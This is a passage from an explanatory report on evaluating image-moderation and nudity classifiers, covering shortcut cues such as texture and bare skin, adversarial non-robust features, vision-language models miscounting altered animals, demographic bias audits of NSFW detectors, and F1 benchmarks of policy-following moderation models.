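| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Testing only at familiar locations would have underestimated the classifier's error rate at new locations by half. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. The background doesn't explain all of it either, because the error rate still more than doubled after cropping removed most of the background. Lighting, camera angle and distance also differ between cameras and may contribute.

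Researchers still use these pictures to test whether a model works in a new place. *WildIng* (2026) uses them alongside photographs from the Serengeti. A platform can easily copy the design by holding back all the pictures from certain countries, groups of users or kinds of camera for testing, instead of a random sample. A large rise in errors means that the classifier depends on something that differs between those pictures and the ones it was trained on, although it doesn't identify what.

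### Texture against shape

To identify the cue a decision depends on, researchers have to control it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A standard network, ResNet-50, labelled the cat "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

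Researchers made 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, and showed them to people and to four networks. They counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. For the other three networks, the share of texture choices ranged from 57.1% to 82.8%.

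The preference for texture depended on the training pictures, since the same kind of network could learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. They also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right category was among its top five answers 70.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted ones. Ordinary photographs evidently contain enough local clues for a network to do well without using an object's overall shape.

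In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the view, which researchers had accepted for years, that such networks favour texture. They point out that the repainted pictures carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, and that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

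Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and took out the colour. A 3 by 3 grid disrupted only the overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

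| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well without texture but very badly without local shape. Better training removed much of that weakness, and CLIP came close to the human results on every cue. The cues that networks relied on also varied with subject matter. Networks trained on satellite pictures depended most on texture, and those trained on medical pictures depended unusually heavily on colour. We therefore can't infer from an ImageNet result which cues a nudity classifier uses.

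The two experiments can both be right, because one tests which cue decides the answer when texture and shape conflict, and the other tests whether shape is enough when texture is removed. Imagine a network that gives 3 points to the category whose texture it detects and 2 points to the category whose shape it detects, then picks the category with the highest total. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network picks "elephant", and texture will decide the answer whenever the two cues conflict. For an ordinary cat with its texture smoothed away, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none, so the network is still right.

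The more relevant result depends on which mistake a platform is worried about. A photograph of a sand dune has the colour and texture of skin but not the shape of a body, so it resembles the conflict test. A photograph from a poor camera lacks fine detail but contains no misleading cue, so it is more like the removal test.

Burgert and colleagues have good evidence that the basic network needed local shape, but their evidence that it needed shape more than texture is weaker. By their own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% may come from this difference in how much of each cue was removed. They acknowledge that no edit removes a cue completely, and that shuffling adds artificial edges that could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

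### Patterns that people cannot see

An experimenter can only remove cues that somebody has thought of, and networks use some cues that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that they look the same to a person but get a different label from a classifier. In one example, the alteration changed a classifier's label for a picture of a panda to "gibbon". An alteration that misleads one network often misleads others, sometimes into the same wrong answer, which random flaws in individual networks would not explain.

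Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks have learned real regularities. Suppose there are two categories, and let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

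E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every such γ. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not push a network to use ears rather than a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

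To test whether such patterns exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered training pictures so that a standard network put each one in a different category, then relabelled each picture with that category. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, as if someone had labelled a dog "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. It did well, although the visible content of its training pictures could not have taught it the right answers.

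They also made a training set that contained mainly robust features. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were much harder to mislead. According to Buckner's review of the debate, *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), these networks were also less accurate on ordinary pictures. One would expect this if the invisible patterns had helped networks label such pictures correctly.

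Buckner reports Wallace's objection that the misleading labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the first network's knowledge may have leaked into the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried that knowledge. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open what kind of thing these features are.

Researchers have mostly treated the image features that adversarial examples exploit either as noise or as real patterns in the world. Buckner suggests that at least some are artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. The Doppler effect is an example. It makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes, though the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who didn't know about the effect would draw a false conclusion about the horn, but weather forecasters use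 it to measure how fast something is approaching.

His closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height, so it could be helpful for timing a heartbeat but dangerous for setting a pacemaker's voltage.

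Buckner thinks we need a theory of where an invisible pattern comes from and when it stops working before we can call a network's use of it a failure or its success with it knowledge. He allows that some invisible patterns may be real. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor and see contrasts in each other's plumage that most people can't. He also connects the problem with Goodman's "grue". The philosopher W. V. Quine held that people are right to trust "green" because evolution shaped their sense of which features matter, but he expected mature sciences to stop relying on that sense. Invisible features might be part of such a science, or they might, like grue, be a poor basis for prediction.

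One of Buckner's proposals is to apply several different methods to the same data and put more trust in the features that all of them find. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, did something similar. They made sets of pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, trained networks on them in four ways, and compared the accuracy with what each method achieved on ordinary pictures. These are some of their results for a small version of ImageNet:

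| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Matching altered copies of a picture, without labels | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Restoring noisy pictures, without labels | 86.1% | 14.1% |

The non-robust features were useful mostly to networks that learned from labels, and Li and colleagues call them shortcuts tied to that training method. This supports Buckner's suspicion, but not conclusively, because both sets of features came from networks trained with labels.

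Invisible patterns may come in several kinds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns linked to visible features from others that are accidents of the data set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples involve no useful feature and are blind spots of one network.

Training can also bring networks closer to human vision. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo on classifiers trained to withstand small alterations to images. The alterations that still changed these classifiers' answers also changed people's answers, while random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. This suggests the trained networks were no longer using patterns that people can't see.

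A nudity classifier might depend on a cue that people can't see, such as a trace of how phones process skin tones. A phone software update could then suddenly change the classifier's error rate, and moderators would see no difference in the pictures.

### Altered animals and vision-language models

Vision-language models have another source of shortcuts, because their training text includes a great deal about what things are usually like. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg, such as a three-legged bird or a five-legged puma, and asked five leading models of the time to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time, although they had answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly.

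Across seven kinds of picture, including logos and chessboards, their accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. Accuracy rose to 38.14% when Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds. The models' poor performance wasn't simply bad eyesight. A simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, got the leg question right 95.26% of the time. The information was available, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. (Some of the tasks were hard for people too, whose accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%.)

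Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a more careful version with newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures that were the same except for one edit, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People checked every pair. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, then chose from four possible counts:

| | Usual count | Altered count |
|---|---|---|
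| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Models (average of 16) | 91.6% | 49.5% |

For altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the usual count. Random miscounting would have spread the errors more evenly. The models also did worse when a part was removed than when one was added. With a part removed, they gave the usual count in about two-thirds of cases.

Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below two smaller models that anyone can download. A test that uses only ordinary pictures can't show whether a model is counting or remembering, because both give the right answer.

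Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Calling a parrot "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name wasn't what prompted the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal was part of the problem. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered also added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8, but none of these changes came close to closing the gap.

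Today's strongest models are newer than any of these and may do better. The two studies used different pictures and questions, so they do not measure progress between 2025 and 2026. They are still a reason to test a vision-language model on unusual pictures before using it for moderation. A model that gives the number of legs a puma normally has might also give the clothes people normally wear on a beach, though neither study tested that.

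### Changing one cue at a time

The paired pictures in *CounterCount* are a good model for testing a moderation classifier. Take a platform that forbids visible genitals, buttocks and female nipples, and suspects that its classifier is really responding to beaches or to bare skin in general. It could proceed as follows, using lawful pictures of consenting adults:

1. List the suspected cues. Users' appeals, heat maps and pictures on which two classifiers disagree are good places to look.
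2. Change one cue and keep the concept fixed. Move the person from the beach to a plain room, or replace a swimsuit with a wetsuit.
3. Change the concept and keep the cues fixed. Take the swimsuit away, but add a shirt over the shoulders so that the total amount of bare skin stays the same.
4. Have people who haven't seen the scores check that each edit changed only what it was meant to change.
5. Compare the changes in score, over many pictures.

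This table uses invented scores for two imaginary classifiers to show how to read the results. Both classifiers flag pictures that score above 0.8.

| Picture | What changed | Classifier A (invented) | Classifier B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit on a beach | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Swimsuit in a plain room | Beach removed | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Wetsuit on a beach | Most bare skin covered | 0.20 | 0.08 |
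| Nude on a beach, shirt over shoulders | Nudity added, same amount of skin | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Classifier A flags the nude, but it also flags the swimsuit. Its score falls by 0.65 when the skin is covered and rises by only 0.05 when the person becomes nude, so it mainly detects bare skin. The beach has a small effect on its score. Classifier B's score rises by 0.78 with nudity and hardly changes with bare skin or the beach. The two classifiers could get identical results on a test set where the nudes show a lot of skin and everyone else is fully dressed.

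Differences between scores can mislead near 0 and 1, where scores have little room to change. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1. Log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)) for a score q, are safer to compare. For classifier A, covering the skin lowers the log-odds by 3.12, removing the beach lowers them by 0.35, and adding nudity raises them by 0.46. Covering the skin therefore still changes the log-odds almost seven times as much as adding nudity does.

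The editing itself can also change the score, as the artificial edges in the shuffled pictures may have done. To measure this, the platform can use the same software to swap one beach for another. If that swap alone moves the score by 0.05, the change shown in the table for removing the beach is not evidence that the score depends on the beach.

Cues can also substitute for each other, as texture and shape do in the network that awards points. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a classifier gives a harmless picture 0.85. The score is 0.84 without the beach, 0.83 without the skin, and 0.10 without both. Changing one cue at a time would make both cues look irrelevant, although either is enough to get the picture flagged. The platform should therefore also remove suspected cues in pairs.

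This procedure finds only the cues on the list, and nobody would have listed a source tag or a strip of blue padding. That is a reason to also use Beery and colleagues' test on pictures from new places. If a classifier passes the test for every edit but makes twice as many mistakes on uploads from a country that wasn't in its training data, the list is incomplete.

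## Checking nudity classifiers for wrongly flagged people and scenes

A nudity classifier might flag a harmless holiday photograph because annotators labelled similar pictures as nude, or because it uses a cue such as bare skin as a shortcut. The category may also be so vague that people can't agree whether the flag is a mistake. Depending on the cause, a platform can correct the labels, weaken the shortcut by adding safe training pictures that contain the cue, or define the category more precisely.

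### Red lips and navels

In 2016 Ryan Compton examined an early version of the nudity model from Clarifai, an image-recognition company. Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity* describes two methods. One of them, occlusion sensitivity, needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Get the model's score for the whole picture.
2. Cover one square patch and get the score again.
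3. Record how far the score has dropped.
4. Move the patch a little and repeat, until it has been everywhere in the picture.
5. Give each pixel the average drop over all the patches that covered it, and display the results as a heat map.

If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when the patch covers the torso, but only to 0.89 when it covers a wall, the score depends far more on the torso than on the wall. Moving the patch in smaller steps gives a finer map but takes longer. For a 640 by 480 pixel picture, moving a 64-pixel patch 48 pixels at a time takes 140 runs of the model, while moving it 3 pixels at a time takes about 34,000.

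Compton covered parts of a photograph of Lena Söderberg, whose picture engineers have long used for testing. Covering her bare skin moved the model's rating furthest toward safe. The map of these effects was too blurry to show more than that. It also couldn't show whether the model detects nudity or only skin, since covering a nude body also covers skin.

The other method runs the network backwards, from its output to the pixels, to find which details would raise the model's pornography score. On hardcore pornography it picked out genitals, nipples and buttocks, as intended, but on milder pictures it picked out red lips and navels. Compton concluded that the safe training pictures had probably included too few red lips and navels, so the model had learned to use them as shortcuts. Clarifai's 428,271 test pictures would not have revealed this, because they had the same gap.

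### Everyday pictures of women

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured how often three publicly available classifiers flag harmless pictures of people:

- NSFW-CNN is a conventional network with five categories: "porn", "hentai", "sexy", "drawings" and "neutral". It flags a picture that scores above 0.7 for "porn".
- CLIP-classifier passes CLIP's representation of a picture to a small network trained on about 242,000 examples. Its threshold is also 0.7.
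- CLIP-distance has no nudity training of its own. It flags a picture if CLIP's representation is too close to any of 17 undisclosed concepts, which its developers specified as text. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses it to black out its own pictures.

The pictures came from GCC, a collection that a program gathered from the web, and MSCOCO, a collection showing everyday objects and scenes. In earlier projects, annotators had recorded whether each person looked like a woman or a man and whether their skin was lighter or darker, and for GCC they had also estimated age. The groups therefore reflect how people looked to annotators, which may differ from how they identify. Leu and colleagues used only pictures in which everyone belonged to the same group, and treated all of them as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

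| Share flagged | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

In GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged about 750 of 4,037 pictures of women and about 47 of 7,069 pictures of men. It flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things, such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Many of the flagged men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming, which suggests that a feminine appearance makes the classifiers more likely to label a picture as nudity.

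The 18.53% figure probably overstates the error rate, because GCC was collected more loosely and may include some pictures that a strict platform would forbid. This is less of a concern for MSCOCO, where CLIP-classifier still flagged women more than six times as often as men.

All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often. For CLIP-classifier on GCC, the rates were 8.35% for lighter skin and 1.91% for darker skin. The 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people are enough to rule out chance for a gap this large, though Leu and colleagues advise caution because lighter-skinned people were about eight times as common. A bigger problem is that they didn't separate skin tone from gender. Gender could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because that would require women to make up about 43% of the lighter-skinned group and only 7% of the darker-skinned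 one.

A shortcut could produce both patterns. Eden's *Nudity detection in AI* describes a set of 90 nude pictures that a blogger used to compare commercial tools. All of them showed women, and only about 15 showed women who weren't white. Training on pictures like these would reward a model for treating femininity and light skin as signs of nudity.

NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance flagged children under 15 more often than any other age group, at 1.07% and 9.13%, while CLIP-classifier flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often, at 12.31%. NSFW-CNN's figure is based on only eight flagged pictures. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, so the classifiers may be reacting to bare skin.

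### What the pixel maps add

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a picture led to a flag. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map from a late layer of the network by how strongly it affects the score, then adds them up. For the other two they used RISE, a form of occlusion that covers random regions instead of one moving patch.

NSFW-CNN's maps highlighted hands, women's faces and the mouths of people eating. CLIP-classifier's maps centred on the face in almost every picture. In one, the map marked a woman's face although a man with much more bare skin stood next to her. CLIP-distance responded to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. Neither of the other classifiers flagged the pictures that showed only food. CLIP-distance wasn't trained on nudity labels, so bad labels can't explain its error. Some of its 17 concepts probably have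 shapes similar to these foods, which would make the error a kind of shortcut.

A heat map shows where a cue is but not what it is. A map centred on a woman's face could mean that the classifier responds to femininity, close-ups, open mouths or facial skin. Leu and colleagues say they don't know why eating and hands matter. All their examples are pictures that the classifiers flagged, and if the maps also centre on faces in unflagged pictures, they don't explain the flags. With RISE, the network may also react to the gaps themselves, because a picture with random regions missing looks unlike anything in the training data.

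Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the horse pictures and confirmed what their maps had shown. A similar test here could replace a woman's face with a man's, leave the rest of the picture alone and compare the scores. Without such a test, the audit's claim that women's faces are a stronger signal than men's bare torsos is only a plausible hypothesis. The difference in flag rates doesn't depend on the maps, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it.

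### Where the labels came from

NSFW-CNN was trained on pictures that scripts had collected, mostly from Reddit. In the documentation for the scripts, *NSFW Data Scraper*, alex000kim (2019) warns that the data are noisy and the categories "loosely defined". A picture's label depended mainly on the forum it came from, so a close-up of a smiling face posted to a pornographic forum would be labelled "porn". Some of NSFW-CNN's errors with faces may therefore come from its labels.

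The "sexy" category ranged from nude photographs to bikinis. According to Synced (2019), it originally included beach volleyball too. A month later, Synced reported that many pictures were in the wrong category. The audit counted only the "porn" score, so a high "sexy" score alone wouldn't have made a volleyball player a false positive. But according to the documentation, a network trained on these data tended to confuse the two categories.

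It is harder to tell whether CLIP-classifier's wrong flags come from bad labels or from a shortcut it learned. Schuhmann (2022) says in *CLIP based NSFW Detector* that people labelled only part of its training data by hand. Anyone with access to the data could check how its everyday pictures of women are labelled. If many are labelled NSFW, the labels are at fault. If they are labelled safe, or the data contains hardly any such pictures, the classifier has learned a shortcut.

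Researchers' own collections have vague categories too. *A Novel Pornographic Visual Content Classifier*, an earlier paper by the team behind the 2022 collection LSPD, starts from a dictionary definition that mentions the purpose of sexual excitement, but concludes that a picture is pornographic if it contains naked people. That leaves out the purpose, which would exempt a medical photograph. LSPD itself then put some explicit nudity under "sexy". NudeNet, from 2019, doesn't do this, and AdultContent, from 2017, has no such middle category.

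In a 2023 comparison, Akyon and Temizel tested a safety checker from LAION, an organisation that publishes image collections. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For "sexy" pictures, the checker scored 0.86 on the NudeNet collection but only 0.62 on LSPD, probably in large part because the two collections define "sexy" differently. Networks trained on each collection also did worst on "sexy" pictures. The best one on LSPD scored 0.96 for "porn" and 0.91 for "sexy".

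Akyon and Temizel found little difference between most of the networks and concluded that these collections had become too easy to show which networks were better. They recommend giving each picture several levels of label, because one platform may accept cleavage but not lingerie. They also hope for culturally sensitive classifiers, but none of their tests compares cultures, and categories such as "safe" leave unclear whose standards apply. Clarifai is unusually open about its standard, saying that its current model predicts whether a picture is safe for viewing "in American workplaces".

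Defining a category more precisely can reduce errors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) tested a vision-language model on a rule against people in swimwear spreading their legs "in a suggestive way". The model was much more accurate when the rule specified legs spread more than 90 degrees. But that rule may ban a picture of a gymnast and allow one that most people would find suggestive.

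Members of the LSPD team have since replaced their broad categories with four body parts. *FS-LSPD* (Phan, Che and Vu, 2026) describes the new collection, which also includes harmless pictures of people. These should discourage a model from treating every person as a sign of nudity. The team masked the faces in the sensitive pictures to protect privacy. If the harmless pictures have no masks, a model could learn that a masked face means nudity.

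### Tests of "raciness"

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell tools that score pictures for sexual content, and some also rate "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is. Two journalists tested these tools on hundreds of photographs for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and a picture of two men in underwear a score of 14%. Differences in pose or lighting may have contributed to the gap.

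A better-controlled test used one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro. In long trousers and with a bare chest, he scored below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and to 99% when the bra was next to him. Bare skin can't explain the rise, because wearing the bra covered some of his. The tool evidently responded to the bra, even with no woman in the picture. It learned to reproduce the judgement of Microsoft's annotators if they labelled most pictures of bras as racy. But if they labelled only some that way, because of what else was in the picture, the tool is using the bra as a shortcut.

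Amazon's and Microsoft's tools also gave different labels to a picture from the US National Cancer Institute that demonstrates a breast examination. Amazon's tool labelled it "explicit nudity", which is defensible because the picture shows a bare breast. Microsoft's tool labelled it explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, which is wrong under any sensible definition. A platform that automatically removes everything with either label would take the picture down whichever tool it used.

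Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested to the Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies knows who labelled them. Rastogi and colleagues found that women gave slightly higher harm ratings than men, so a mostly male team isn't an obvious explanation, although their raters were judging harm rather than raciness. Microsoft replied that its initial checks had found no sign of more false positives for women. The Guardian article gives examples but no false positive rates, so it isn't enough to show whether Microsoft is right.

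### Newer models

Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested vision-language models on the GCC pictures from the 2024 audit. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Models that reasoned before answering weren't consistently less biased. A platform that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that the bias will disappear or stay in the same direction.

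The older classifiers also remain in use. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* uses CLIP-classifier to clean collections of training images, with a default threshold of 0.5. At that setting, it would flag every image it flagged at 0.7 in the audit, and probably more. Even at 0.7, filtering the audit's GCC pictures would raise the ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women from 1.75 to 2.14. NVIDIA advises users to adjust the threshold after looking at a sample of scores.

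Researchers also use such classifiers for measurement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applies an NSFW detector from 2018 to AI-generated pictures of women and men to see which are more sexualised. If that detector has the bias that Leu and colleagues found in others, it will exaggerate the difference.

*What counts as harm?* (2026) tested several commercial tools on 100 thumbnails of pornographic videos and found that they flagged guns as violent but missed strangulation. A gun is a distinctive object, whereas recognising strangulation requires working out what one person is doing to another. The tools may have lacked that ability, or their definition of violence may not have included strangulation.

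### Cautious threshold or poor grasp

A vendor can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the classifier only produces scores. *PEDA 376K* notes that most such services leave the final yes-or-no decision to their users. A platform for children might reasonably remove ten beach photographs to catch one nude. Its false positives would then result from its policy and be little evidence of whether the model can recognise nudity.

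*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) set NudeNet's threshold at 0.8 because it flagged too many harmless pictures at lower settings. But a stricter threshold can only increase the number of misses, and some detectors already miss a lot. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that one detector researchers use to test image generators missed 21% of the nudity in one collection and 25% in another.

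Changing a classifier's threshold doesn't change which of two pictures scores higher. If a woman eating lunch scores 0.75 and a naked man scores 0.60, any threshold that flags the man also flags the woman. To check for such errors, a platform can pair each forbidden picture with each harmless one and count how often the forbidden picture scores higher. A result of 100% means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, while 50% means the scores are no better than chance at telling them apart. Pairing naked men with clothed women would be a particularly good test.

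In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on pornography from Reddit, nudes from the art website WikiArt, and 143 artworks that social networks had removed. They counted the pornography as forbidden and all the art as safe.

| Share flagged | Pornography | WikiArt nudes | Removed artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
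| NudeNet | 95.8% | 8.0% | 34.7% |
| Yahoo's classifier | 94.7% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Bumble's Private Detector | 72.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is simply more permissive. Yahoo's classifier is worse than NudeNet at telling pornography from the WikiArt nudes, and its threshold doesn't explain the difference. To catch as much pornography as NudeNet, it would need a lower threshold, and would then flag at least 35.8% of the nudes, compared with NudeNet's 8.0%. Its developers had left drawings out of its scope. Whether flagging artistic nudes is an error depends on the moderation policy. The policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) forbids artistic nudity even when it has no sexual intent.

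Riccio and colleagues then retrained all three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography. The classifiers correctly labeled more than 95% of new pictures from those two sources, but still flagged about 40% of the removed artworks. The team inferred that the picture alone may not contain enough information to classify it. It seems at least as likely that the classifiers learned to tell paintings from photographs, which would produce the same results. WikiArt has many paintings, the pornography was mostly photographic, and two-thirds of the removed artworks were photographs or looked like them. CLIP also did better with only the picture and a few general phrases such as "nude art" and "porn". It flagged 15.3% of the removed artworks and 82.8% of the pornography, beating Private Detector on both.

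Vendors have another defence for the gap between women and men. If most nudes on a platform show women, a blurry picture of a woman is more likely to be a nude than a blurry picture of a man, and an ideal classifier would score it higher. This defence only covers unclear pictures, so it doesn't excuse flagging a clear picture of a woman eating lunch.

Leu and colleagues tested no nudes, partly for ethical reasons, so their audit didn't measure how well the classifiers separate nude women from clothed ones. A platform with lawful test pictures could plot recall against the false positive rate for women and men separately. If the two curves match, the classifier recognises nudity equally well in both groups but gives higher scores to people who look female. If the false positive rate for women is higher at every level of recall, the classifier is worse at telling nude women from clothed women,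 and changing the threshold won't fix that.

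## Testing whether a model can apply a written moderation rule

Retraining can change which pictures a nudity classifier flags, but the classifier can't take a written rule as input. A vision-language model can take both a picture and a rule, so a tester can change the rule and see whether the model's verdict changes with it. This comes closer to testing for the ability to draw conclusions from a label, which Brandom's parrot lacked.

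### From picture and policy to verdict

Singh and colleagues built NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 moderator on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. A template combines the platform's policy, the picture and any accompanying text into one sequence. If the platform supplies no policy, the template inserts a default list of two dozen categories, such as violence and fraud. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model can process alongside the words. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the operator has switched reasoning on, it writes a short explanation first.

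A platform can get a score from a model that gives its verdict as a word, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderator built at the Chinese company Ant Group that uses these probabilities. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" has 0.15, the score for "unsafe" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. In one mode, the moderator stops there if the score is high enough. Otherwise it goes through the policy one rule at a time, marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives a final answer. Checking every case this way takes 7.28 seconds on average, while checking only the uncertain ones reduces the average to 0.67 seconds.

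A model's verdict can be influenced by both the written policy and what the model learned in training about which pictures people usually call unsafe. An ordinary policy mostly agrees with what the model learned, so a good score on it doesn't show that the model used the policy.

### Scores under a fixed rule

Most benchmarks keep one rule throughout and report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

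F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. F1 is easy to misread because it doesn't count the harmless pictures that the model leaves alone. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of forbidden pictures in the test, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.67 if half the pictures are forbidden and 0.18 if a tenth are.

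Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) set an early baseline with *UnsafeBench*. They collected about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy and labelled them themselves, with only moderate agreement (0.47). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, had an F1 of 0.709 overall, 0.847 on sexual pictures and 0.423 on hateful ones. Two smaller open models scored 0.549 and 0.559, slightly below the 0.57 they would have scored by flagging every picture, since 40% were unsafe.

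Qu and colleagues also varied the instruction they gave GPT-4V. It scored 0.61 when they asked only whether a picture was safe, 0.68 when they added a definition of the category, and 0.71 when they also told it to forget its own definition of unsafe images. The added definition evidently hadn't fully replaced what the model had learned in training.

By 2026 the best scores were higher, but performance was still uneven. These are some of the F1 scores that Bai and colleagues report for pictures without any accompanying text:

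| Model | Nudity | Weapons | Violence | Hateful memes | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.828 | 0.003 | 0.188 | 0.650 | 0.432 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.543 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.842 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.919 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.788 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older moderation model from Meta, does nearly as well as GPT-5.1 on nudity. On weapons its F1 is 0.0025, so it caught roughly one weapon picture in 800, unless nearly all its flags were wrong. It may recognise guns but not flag them, since Meta designed it to check conversations about images, and a photograph of a gun doesn't necessarily break the rules it learned. A platform that tested it only on nudity would get a very misleading idea of what it catches.

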